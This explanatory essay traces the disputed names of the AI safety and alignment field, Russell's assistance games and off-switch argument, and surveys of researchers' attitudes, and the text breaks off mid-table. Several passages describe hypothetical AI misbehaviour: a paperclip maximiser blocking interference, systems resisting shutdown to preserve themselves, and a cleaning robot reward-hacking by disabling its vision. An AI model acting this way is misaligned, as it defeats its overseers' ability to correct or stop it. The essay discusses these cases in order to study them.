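# AI safety, AI alignment, beneficial AI, human-compatible AI: the dispute over what to call the field

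## Where the names came from and why each was chosen

Researchers who try to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from harming people have never agreed on a name for their work. Most now call it "AI safety" or "AI alignment", while some have preferred "Friendly AI", "the control problem", "beneficial AI" or "human-compatible AI". These names mostly refer to the same problem. Engineers can make a machine very good at reaching an objective, but they do not know how to write an objective that includes everything people care about, and the machine has no reason to protect whatever is left out. The result is a nuisance if the machine is weak, but a machine that can outthink its makers could do irreversible damage, and it might resist being switched off because that would stop it from reaching its objective.

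### "Friendly AI" and the "control problem"

The oldest of these names, "Friendly AI", comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term for "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. It meant outward behaviour that a person would roughly call friendly, and did not commit anyone to a particular design, such as copying the human instinct for friendship into a machine. He did rule out solutions that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing false information, because they might work for a while but would then fail completely.

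MIRI staff have since said that definition was deliberately broad, because they thought a narrower one would make researchers more likely to lose sight of the larger question of how powerful AI could turn out well in the long run. The name also became attached to an ambitious answer to that question. Under the heading "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, wherever those wishes agree. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes the idea as a design philosophy more than a blueprint, and notes that it leaves open how much agreement would be enough.

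Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the subject to a much larger public with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His best-known example is a machine with the trivial goal of making paperclips, which turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory and blocks anyone who tries to interfere. Bostrom used the term "the control problem" for the problem of getting good outcomes from an AI far more capable than people. The term covered both giving the machine suitable motives and restraining a machine whose motives are bad, for example by limiting its abilities or by shutting it in a secure computer with no way to act on the world, which researchers call "boxing".

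According to MIRI, the institute and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, were by then looking for a replacement for "the Friendly AI problem", as the field was starting to attract serious researchers. Neither MIRI nor Russell liked "the control problem".

### The switch to "alignment" in 2014

On 14 November 2014 Edge.org published a conversation entitled "The Myth of AI", in which several contributors dismissed fears of superintelligent machines. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), a reply added later that month, attributed the problem to competent decision-making rather than evil intent or machine consciousness. A designer gives a system a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, but that function may not match human values, which are hard to define. A capable enough system will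 also try to preserve itself and gather resources, because both help with almost any task.

Russell gave a mathematical reason why small omissions matter. Suppose the state of the world depends on *n* variables and the objective includes only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. An optimiser will often push the other variables to extreme values, since doing so doesn't lower its score and may raise it slightly. If one of those variables is something people need, the "best" solution can be terrible. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He called the task of preventing it "the value alignment problem", and he wanted AI researchers to change their goal from building pure intelligence to building intelligence provably aligned with human values.

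MIRI was changing its vocabulary in the same weeks. Drafts of its research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but used "aligned AI" by 20 November. MIRI released the finished document, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), on 23 December (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). It called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", and divided the work into three questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct the mistakes they will inevitably make in the first version.

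Who coined the term is less clear. MIRI staff recall Russell proposing "alignment" in conversation in 2014, before anyone used it publicly as a name for the field, and Yudkowsky has credited him with "value alignment problem". But when the host of a later public event asked Russell, he said he had not coined the name. Nate Soares of MIRI skimmed a colleague's account of how the institute's terms had changed and said it did not quite match his recollection. The dated drafts do not settle this, because Russell's essay dates from the same four weeks in which the wording changed, so MIRI could have taken the word from a conversation or from the essay. The institute had also written earlier of systems "aligned" with human values or with their programmers' intentions, as one phrase among many.

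The longer phrase, "value alignment", is older still. *User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Schachter, 2002), a paper for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), treated a person and a machine as an instance of the principal-agent problem, which arises when someone delegates a task to a party with different interests. It proved that certain conditions for trust can always be created, even when the machine perceives and acts on the world very differently from its user. The paper drew little attention, with only 18 citations some two decades later, and nobody has shown that Russell got the phrase from it. Most likely, he suggested words already in loose circulation and MIRI adopted them as a name.

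### Why its supporters preferred "alignment"

Yudkowsky (2015) makes the fullest case for the word "alignment" in *AI alignment*, a reference page he began in March 2015 and revised in January 2017. He explained the word by comparison with a rocket, which engineers still have to point in a particular direction once they have built it. He found that "control problem" could sound adversarial, as though the rocket were already heading the wrong way and its makers had to wrestle with it. He objected that "AI safety" understated how far the work is part of designing the machine, since civil engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for bridges that stay up. Russell has also used the bridge comparison, to argue against having a separate field at all.

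Later defenders of the name added a different objection to "safety". They argued that the word may lead people to conclude that a safe but useless machine would be a success, or that researchers should never accept any risk. Harmless AI systems already exist, and they do nothing to stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. On this view, the hard part is making a system powerful enough to prevent that without it killing everyone. One of these defenders, following Yudkowsky, was willing to call such a system "safe" if deploying it carried at most a 50% chance of killing over a billion people, which is far more risk than ordinary safety standards allow. The reasoning was that present methods make catastrophe almost certain, so a team that could lower the chance to 50% would have solved most of the problem and could soon lower it much further. Readers who doubt that catastrophe is almost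 certain have less reason to give up the word "safety".

MIRI also dropped "value" from Russell's phrase. Its staff did not want people to mistake one part of the problem, getting a machine to learn what humans value, for the whole problem. They also thought "value alignment" could be misread as a negotiation between two parties, each with its own values.

### Three senses of one word

People still meant different things by "alignment" after "value" was dropped. MIRI and Russell had understood "Friendly AI" somewhat differently, and they carried that difference into the new term. Paul Christiano, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, then gave it his own meaning.

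MIRI defined alignment in terms of outcomes. Yudkowsky's page describes it as the whole topic of how to develop advanced machine intelligence so that running it "produces good outcomes in the real world", which includes boxing and limits on a machine's abilities if they help. But MIRI's usage varied. In its second agenda, in July 2016, it used "aligned" as shorthand for aligned with the interests of a system's operators. Its researchers also came to favour a very modest test case, in which an AI must produce two strawberries identical down to the cell, with no strange or disruptive side effects. They picked strawberries to keep moral philosophy out of the discussion.

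Russell's usage concerned the machine's values and included moral philosophy. In his slides on value alignment, he lists the obvious difficulties (humans are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and values differ across individuals and cultures) and predicts that moral philosophy will be "a major industry". He was still hopeful, because human behaviour supplies vast evidence about what people want. Other AI researchers who borrowed his phrase did not always mean the values of humanity. In *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017), a contributor to the political-science blog Duck of Minerva pressed people in the field on what they meant by "value-aligned AI" and usually heard "the user's values", which an economist would call preferences. These were informal conversations, with no count of the answers, but they suggest that the phrase's meaning had already begun to shift.

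Christiano wrote about "AI control" until 2017, when Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested "AI alignment" to him in an email discussion. Christiano later thought he had misunderstood what Bensinger intended. *AI alignment topics*, his funding notice from about that time, still defined the term broadly, as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". By April 2018 he had narrowed it to mean that an AI is trying to do what a person wants. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he called this "intent alignment". An AI aligned in this sense can still make honest mistakes, such as buying apples because it wrongly believes its owner likes them.

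The same machine can meet one of the three senses but not another. Suppose a highly capable AI runs a fishing fleet. It sincerely tries to do what its owner wants, asks when it is unsure and never deceives him. He wants the largest possible catch this year, whatever happens to the fish, so the fleet empties the sea and the coastal towns lose their livelihood.

- **Intent sense (Christiano):** the AI is aligned with its owner.
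- **Value sense (Russell):** it is not aligned, because it serves one man's wishes against the values of everybody else.
- **Outcome sense (MIRI):** it is not aligned either, because running it did harm.

Now suppose the authorities fit the nets with a lock that the AI cannot override, and the fish survive. The AI's motives and values have not changed, so Christiano and Russell would have no reason to change their verdicts. But in the outcome sense of alignment, the lock is successful alignment work.

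Christiano thought the outcome sense was far too broad because it would include nearly everyone in AI, since even those who simply make systems more capable believe their work helps to produce good outcomes. He also held that MIRI's 2014 definition was basically the same as his own. The researcher Wei Dai replied that the broad usage came first, and worried that the narrow one would draw attention away from urgent problems, such as a well-meaning AI that talks people into wrong moral beliefs. Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to settle which research matters most. The evidence doesn't clearly support either of them on the history. The 2014 agenda defines alignment by the goals a system pursues, but the clearly broad wording on Yudkowsky's page can be securely dated only from the revision of January 2017. Carroll (2018) surveyed the literature that December in *Overview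 of current AI Alignment Approaches* and found no single accepted definition.

### "AI safety", and why some added "existential"

While MIRI and its readers argued over "alignment", many other researchers called the work "AI safety". David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who has long worked on extinction risk, dates the adoption of that name to around 2015. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (2026), he sees the choice of name as an effort to make concern about extinction respectable by grouping it with problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. This is one participant's interpretation of other people's motives, but it fits the best-known paper of the period.

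Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and Christiano was among them. Their subject was accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and they pointed out that accidents arise in almost any engineering discipline. They chose not to argue from superintelligence. Such extreme scenarios, they wrote, were unnecessary and could lead to speculative discussions that lack precision. Their running example was an office cleaning robot, which could go wrong in five ways:

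- It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a negative side effect).
- Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision (reward hacking).
- It has to decide which stray objects are rubbish and cannot keep asking people (scalable oversight).
- It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration).
- It takes habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

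A researcher with no opinion about superintelligence could run experiments on any of these problems. The paper still reflected the larger worry, since it said the same problems would probably become more important as AI systems grew more capable and took on bigger roles in society. But a reader could accept the whole research programme without sharing that worry.

Supporters of "safety" also think that outsiders understand it better. A teacher who covers the subject with undergraduates at Smith College in Massachusetts prefers it for that reason. Another defender argued that the word at least brings to mind machines that misbehave and hurt people, so human extinction can then be presented as an extreme case of a familiar hazard. AI researchers asked to aim for "good outcomes", by contrast, will take the phrase to mean whatever they already do. These are impressions from classrooms and conversations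 about how well people understand the word, and they don't show whether it describes the problem correctly.

The breadth that made "safety" acceptable also made it less useful to people whose main concern was extinction. For a time they distinguished "long-term" from "short-term" safety, but those terms assumed that the danger was far off. Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) is a long technical report on "existential safety". They knew of no other technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. In their account, existential safety overlaps with the safety of present-day systems but is not the same thing. The AI systems of 2020 could kill individuals, as a self-driving car can, but could not threaten the species. A technique that solves today's problem may help with both kinds of safety if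 it also works on far more capable systems. If it doesn't, it can give people a false sense of security. They added that problems few people would call safety problems, such as the fairness and accountability of AI systems, could become existential once AI runs much more of the world.

Krueger has since written that people popularised "AI existential safety" specifically to counter the dilution of "AI safety". He recalls that when he joined the British government's AI Security Institute as a research director, his fellow director Yarin Gal called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety one. The longer name can also mislead, because many listeners take "existential" to mean only extinction, while its technical sense also covers a future in which humanity survives but permanently loses most of its potential. Critch and Krueger deliberately focused on extinction because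 it is relatively concrete and almost everyone agrees that it would be bad. Burden et al. use a broader definition that includes any risk of comparable moral weight.

### How "alignment" spread

Christiano's blog was called "AI Control" in 2016 and "AI Alignment" by 2018. Rohin Shah started a newsletter with "alignment" in its title in April 2018, and the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, opened in July. That November, a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a research programme on the "agent alignment problem", which it framed in terms of the user's intentions. Wikipedia's editors changed a heading from "motivation control" to "alignment" in April 2020, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* brought the phrase to general readers that October.

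Russell did much to start the use of "alignment", but he moved to "beneficial", the term in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter. The subtitle of his 2019 book returned to "the problem of control". In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger reported that "AI alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the usual name for technical work on existential risk, and that it was the more specific term.

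## "Beneficial" and "human-compatible" AI: the case against a separate field

While Yudkowsky and MIRI wanted a better name for a specialist field, Russell came to argue that the field should not be separate, because keeping AI from harming people is part of building AI properly. In his 2017 slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, he asked whether the field of AI could redefine itself, noting that a civil engineer says "I design bridges", not "I design bridges that don't fall down". In 2019, in slides with the same title, he turned this into a slogan: "It isn't 'AI safety,' it's AI". A year later, in *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, he made the same point about AI ethics: "It's not AI Ethics, it's AI".

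Russell has also used the comparison to criticize AI developers, too many of whom, he complains, think other people should worry about how their products are used (reported in Conn, 2017, *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*). Nobody would let a civil engineer design a bridge and leave someone else to worry about whether it stays up.

Yudkowsky used the same bridge comparison to defend "alignment" against "safety", but he and his colleagues still treated alignment as a separate subject. Soares (2016), in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, separated research that makes AI more capable from research that makes it safer, and put alignment theory in the second group. He asked readers to imagine that people had invented aircraft before they understood calculus or celestial mechanics. The bridge comparison can support either side because it describes a mature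 profession. Engineers can treat stability as an ordinary part of the job because they already have a theory of structures. Russell thinks he has the beginnings of an equivalent theory for AI. If AI has no such theory, specialists may have to develop one before everyone else can use it.

### What "provably beneficial" means

Russell traces the problem to the way AI researchers defined intelligence. A person is intelligent to the extent that her actions can be expected to achieve her objectives. Researchers applied the same definition to machines, and since machines have no objectives of their own, people had to supply them. In what Russell calls the "standard model" of AI, the designer specifies a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. He said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that he realised around 2013 that this model was a mistake. People can reset a weak machine and correct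 its objective, but a more intelligent machine would defeat them, as it would at chess.

His alternative changes whose objectives count. Machines are *beneficial*, he proposes, to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve our objectives. A machine cannot read those objectives directly, so it has to work with incomplete knowledge of them. The 2019 slides give three principles for such a machine:

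1. The robot's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The robot is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Its information about them comes from human behaviour.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) uses "behaviour" broadly, to include commands, requests, permissions and even inaction. An instruction to fetch coffee is therefore evidence that the user would prefer to have coffee, but it is not the robot's sole purpose, to pursue even if that means emptying her bank account.

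Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley made this precise with what they call an assistance game. The simplest version has two players, a human and a robot, both trying to maximise the human's reward. Only the human knows what the reward is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward and revises these probabilities as it watches her, so she has a reason to teach it.

In an example from the 2019 slides, a woman values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents, but the robot doesn't know how she values them. She goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot can then make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Making two staples would give her the most immediate value ($1.02), but the robot would conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If she makes one of each, she gives up two cents but shows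 the robot that she values them about equally, so it makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00.

The word "provably" refers to theorems about games like this one. Russell's method in 2017 was to define a formal problem, assume that the robot solves it arbitrarily well, and try to prove that the human is better off with the robot than without it. He said his new Berkeley centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), aimed to reorient AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". "Human-compatible" is the less technical name for the same approach, and also appears in the title of his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*.

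### The off-switch example

A robot with the fixed objective of fetching coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off. A robot that is unsure what its user wants should let her switch it off, because she would do so only if it were doing something wrong, which it aims to avoid.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a robot thinks an action could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to its user, with all values equally likely. It has three options:

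- If it acts at once, the result is worth +10 on average.
- If it switches itself off, the result is worth 0.
- If it proposes the action and lets her decide, there is a 60% chance that the action is good. In those cases it is worth 30 on average, and she lets the robot go ahead. Otherwise she switches it off, which is worth 0. The average is 0.6 × 30 = +18.

Asking her is worth 8 points more than acting at once because she stops the robot from doing harm. More generally, if *U* is the action's value to her, the average of max(*U*, 0) can never be lower than the average of *U*, or lower than 0. It can equal the average of *U*, though, because a robot that is already certain the action is good gains nothing by asking. In the 2019 slides, the robot's incentive to let people switch it off was "positive", but by 2022 Russell was using the more careful "nonnegative".

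The result depends on the user judging correctly. If she has probability *p* of wrongly blocking a good action or approving a harmful one, however good or bad the action is, the average value of asking her falls to 18 − 26*p*. Asking is still better than acting at once if she is wrong 20% of the time (12.8), but not if she is wrong 40% of the time (7.6). Once her error rate passes about 31%, the robot serves her better on average by acting without asking.

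Her mistakes matter even more once the robot has learned something about her. If it now believes the action is worth between −10 and +90, acting at once is worth 40 on average, and asking somebody who never errs is worth 40.5. An error rate of just over 1% removes the reason to ask. Acting without asking serves her better if the robot's beliefs are right, but a robot can be confident and wrong. If it is certain that the action is worth at least +5 when the true figure is −40, it has no reason to ask and goes ahead.

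### How much "provably" promises

Russell's theorems therefore hold only under their assumptions, as he acknowledges. In 2022 he wrote that a robot solving an assistance game has nonnegative value to humans "under certain assumptions" about its initial beliefs. Roughly, the robot must start out treating the truth as possible and must not be too strongly biased against it. He also listed unsolved problems. People's actions don't always reflect their preferences, so a machine that watched someone lose at chess and assumed she was rational might conclude that she wanted to lose. Preferences also change over time, and a machine might gradually mould them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

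Some people who shared Russell's worries criticised the idea of proving that an AI is safe. In an online question-and-answer session, a participant asked staff at MIRI (2016) what "provable AI" would prove. One replied that MIRI was not researching it and that he was not sure what the term would mean. He doubted that developers of very advanced AI could prove anything substantial about how well a system would work in practice, though he expected some decent statistical guarantees. A colleague thought the main difficulty was deciding what properties an aligned system should have, and that proving it had them was a lesser problem. Neither named Russell, but the objection applies to his term. He in effect answered it in the 2017 slides, where he proposed to start with an idealised theory and move it "gradually towards reality".

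That has proved difficult because most AI developers have not adopted his framework. In 2022 Russell thought that over the next decade AI would probably move back from relying on deep learning alone to systems with separate parts that people can understand. So far developers have mostly moved in the opposite direction. In an undated interview, Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he contrasts his work with the "black-box deep learning approach prevalent in today's AI". A theorem about robots that solve assistance games does not apply to systems that were not built to solve them. "Provably beneficial" is a research goal that no leading AI system has yet been shown to meet.

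### From "values" to "preferences", and whose they are

Russell still spoke of values in March 2015. *Why robots must share our values* (Russell, 2015), the World Economic Forum's summary of a video, reports him as saying that humans and machines must share a set of values. The three principles referred to "human values" in the 2017 slides, which also had a page headed "Value alignment", but by 2019 they referred to "preferences".

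Russell explains why he changed "values" to "preferences" in a passage from *Human Compatible*, which Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*. Readers kept asking whose values he would put into the machines, and one critic asked what gave "Western, well-off, white male cisgender scientists such as Russell" the right to decide. Russell blamed the confusion on the two meanings of "value". In ordinary speech, values help people resolve moral dilemmas, while in economics and AI, value measures how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". He had meant the technical sense and thought "preferences" would be clearer. He also regarded "putting in values" as the mistake he was warning against, because the designers would probably get them wrong.

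This explains why Russell gave up "value" but not why he used "alignment" less. A contributor to the forum discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* notes that he never used the term consistently, though he has not rejected it. When Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, argued that humanity has no single set of values for AI to align with, Russell answered that nobody he knew "working on alignment" thought it did.

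Russell thought a machine could learn a separate model of each person's preferences. This would require billions of models, but he pointed out that Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles. An AI that maximised the sum of everyone's utility would then respect different cultures automatically, because an action that affected only one group, such as Chinese people or Americans, would reflect that group's preferences. He said that anyone making decisions, whether an AI, the United Nations, Microsoft or God, has to make trade-offs when preferences conflict.

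That is a good answer to the charge that he would install his own values, but it doesn't remove moral choices from the design. Adding up everyone's utility is itself a contested moral position. Russell's 2019 slides include a well-known objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, the "utility monster", a being that gets so much satisfaction from resources that the sum is highest when it takes everything. The slides also propose that a machine should give no weight to preferences such as sadism. Most people would agree, but somebody still has to decide which preferences to exclude.

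The word "human" also raises the question of whether other beings count. In the 2016 session, a MIRI staff member called "human interests" an unfortunate choice of words and was pretty sure that everyone at the institute thought people should value all sentient life, including any sentient machines. A commenter on the forum post *Don't call it AI alignment* objected that human values had produced war and slavery and still allow people to torture billions of sentient beings every year. Another commenter, at the MIRI session, argued that an AI that served human preferences would protect animals too, because many people care about them and hardly anyone specifically wants them to suffer. On that argument, the protection would last only as long as enough people cared about animals.

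### "Robust and beneficial": the 2015 open letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014, gave the word "beneficial" its widest circulation. Its 2015 open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, says that AI research had so far focused largely on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose". It recommends more research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", and explains the phrase as meaning that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter mentions the possible end of disease and poverty, and "potential pitfalls", but not extinction or superintelligence, and it never uses the word "safety".

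On 11 January 2015, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge announced that the open letter's early signatories included over 70 AI scientists and AI safety researchers (*Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015). Among them were Russell, Yudkowsky, the three founders of DeepMind, and Tom Dietterich, the president of the AAAI. FLI's website now gives a total of 11,251 signatures.

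We can't tell from the signatures whether the word "beneficial" won support that "Friendly AI" had failed to win, because nobody offered researchers the same letter with a different name in it. They may have signed because its request was modest, or because respected colleagues had already signed. Some probably agreed with it before they saw it. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, said in 2016 that several AI researchers had told him they had long shared the concerns but had felt uncomfortable expressing them. Yudkowsky's signature doesn't show that he preferred FLI's wording either, since he began his reference page on "AI alignment" two months later.

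The word "beneficial" also did not protect its users from attack. In December 2015 Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think-tank, published a report that called the new concern about AI "Luddite-induced paranoia". Russell and Tegmark (2015), *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, replied on the website of FLI, whose president was Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They wrote that the word "Luddite" had lost its meaning if it applied to Alan Turing, Bill Gates and Elon Musk. They also said that the "beneficial-AI movement" did not want to slow AI research down, and that it thought accidents that damaged public confidence were a greater threat to the research.

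The first of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which FLI published in 2017, states that the goal of AI research should be "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". When Conn asked experts about this principle, Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, agreed with the goal but found "beneficial" unclear, since it means different things to different people and it is rare to benefit everybody. John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, liked the word for much the same reason, since anyone who uses it has to say who will benefit.

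### The names in 2025 and 2026

FLI still describes its mission as steering technology "towards benefitting life" and away from extreme, large-scale risks, but its demands have changed far more than that language. In September 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It followed this with a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" in March 2026. FLI had earlier promised not to slow AI research down, but that is no longer its position, at least on the most advanced systems.

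Russell has gone back to the word "safe". He is president pro tempore of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, founded in 2024, which has 136 affiliated organisations according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell IASEAI AMA*. Its name combines the two labels that his slides had rejected. His Schmidt Sciences interview describes his research as "provably safe" AI, where he would once have written "provably beneficial". He may not have changed his mind about the bridge analogy, though. The title of London Futurists' late 2023 interview with him, *Don't try to make AI safe*, continues "instead, make safe AI", which keeps the word "safe" and still treats safety as part of the original design.

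## Which names machine-learning researchers accept

There is little evidence on whether a different name would bring more machine-learning researchers into the field, though people who argue about the names often assume that the right one would. Several surveys show what researchers think about the risks of AI, but not whether they would be more willing to do the same work under another name.

### The case for choosing words carefully

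The theory behind the assumption comes from Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. His 2017 paper, *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, distinguishes two ways of getting AI researchers to choose designs that are good for society. Extrinsic measures, such as regulations and financial incentives, put pressure on researchers whether or not they agree. Intrinsic measures make them want to choose such designs, for example through social norms, messengers they respect, or more appealing wording.

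Baum thought intrinsic measures were at least as important, partly because attitudes can decide whether a rule works. Dog owners mostly obey laws about cleaning up after their dogs, although officials rarely enforce them. But a constitutional ban on burning the American flag might lead more people to burn it in protest. If AI researchers react similarly, a name they find insulting or silly could put them off work they would otherwise support. There was little research on AI researchers themselves, so Baum relied on examples from other areas, such as environmental protection. He used the Future of Life Institute's term, "beneficial AI", and the institute partly funded his paper.

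In *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms* (2017), Lee Sharkey proposed replacing "AI risk" with "AI accidents", using the definition of accidents from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He thought that "AI risk" made people think of the most sensational risk, superintelligence, so that sceptics rejected the whole subject even if they worried about smaller failures. Accidents range from a self-driving car crashing, to a household robot cooking the cat when told to "cook something for dinner", to Bostrom's machine turning the world into paperclips. Sceptics could doubt the most extreme accidents and still support research on preventing accidents in general.

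Sharkey also liked the word because it implies that nobody, including the machine, meant any harm. He pointed out that engineers try to prevent car accidents and bridge collapses, and would find the terms "car risk" and "bridge risk" strangely vague.

Some of his readers objected that people might accept a more agreeable term because they took it to mean something else. One wrote that AI researchers already worry about ordinary accidents, so they might welcome "preventing AI accidents" while thinking only of self-driving cars. That reader thought supporters would get fewer funny looks, but only by confusing two issues. Another thought "accident" was the wrong word because it means a departure from how a system normally works, whereas the main fear is of a system that does exactly what its designers specified, with terrible results. A third worried that computer scientists might relabel their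 work as safety to get funding, as chemists had done with nanotechnology when it was fashionable.

"Beneficial" has the same weakness. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who signed the 2015 open letter, admitted that its request might seem odd, asking in *Artificial intelligence* (2015), "Who in their right mind would not want AI to be beneficial?" Somebody can want beneficial AI without accepting that people might lose control of it. If the name is meant to get more people working on reliability, their reasons for joining don't matter much. They matter more if the aim is to prevent extinction, because people who don't have that danger in mind may choose problems that have little to do with it.

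One of Sharkey's readers suggested testing "risk" against "accidents" in the next survey of AI researchers. The organisers could describe the same research to everyone, varying only its name, and ask people whether they would work on it or fund it. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with these or any of the other names.

### What the surveys measured

The closest thing to a test is a pair of surveys that defined AI safety differently. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In September and October 2019, 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey, and 68% said that AI safety should be a higher priority than it was. In a similar survey in 2016, 47% said so.

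Both surveys used the name "AI safety" but defined it differently. The 2016 survey described it as research aimed mainly at minimising the potential risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities, and its examples included long-term existential risks. In 2019, after consulting safety researchers, Zhang and colleagues described it as work to make AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and more likely to do what their operators intend, goals to which few engineers would object. They acknowledged that the new definition might account for some of the increase, though opinion may also have changed in three years. The 68% shows support for making AI reliable, but it is much weaker evidence of support for work on extinction risk.

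A small pilot study in 2022 compared eight introductions to the subject. About 28 researchers, selected at random from authors at three machine-learning conferences, scored each one for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Jacob Steinhardt's essays "More is Different for AI" ranked first. Next came a talk by Vael Gates on what AI researchers think and an article by Sam Bowman urging language researchers to engage with safety, followed by pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. Paul Christiano's talk ranked below these, and Ajeya Cotra's article and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk ranked lowest.

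The participants tended to prefer technical material by other machine-learning researchers. Several commented that they disliked philosophical approaches and the emphasis on existential risk, and asked for more empirical evidence. The names don't explain the ranking, since the pieces by Schulman, Christiano and Cotra all have "alignment" in their titles but finished in three different places.

People who discussed the results online soon objected that the favourite texts covered existential risk less, so the participants may have been judging the content and not the presentation. A gentler text might also persuade more people but lead them to work on less relevant problems. Several people thought the organisers should have asked instead whether any of the texts changed anyone's mind.

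Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) looked more directly at what researchers knew and believed. ("P(doom)" is someone's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. Of the respondents, 77% (78% in the abstract) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

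Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their main goal is. In the detailed results, 21% knew the term well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had heard only the name or not even that. The abstract instead gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all. Yet 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so at least one person in seven accepted something close to the idea without being familiar with the term. "The AI alignment problem" was much better known, with 47% knowing it well or fairly well.

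Field suggests that some researchers are sceptical because they don't know the safety literature. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Among the rest, 41% agreed. But cause and effect could be reversed, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. About 9% of the sample were AI safety researchers, most of them recruited through the fellowship programme that funded the study.

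The study did include an experiment. Field randomly gave each participant one of four readings:

- Russell's 2014 essay on myths and moonshine
- Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future
- a *Wired* article that did not mention existential risk

Participants found Russell's essay the most convincing, but none of the readings had a clear effect on their beliefs. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. The readings also differed in almost every respect, so the experiment could not have isolated the effect of a name.

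A much larger survey seems at first to contradict Field's. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take part in June and July 2024. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but they analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the people invited.

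The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted each of the 3,718 written answers into up to three categories.

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |

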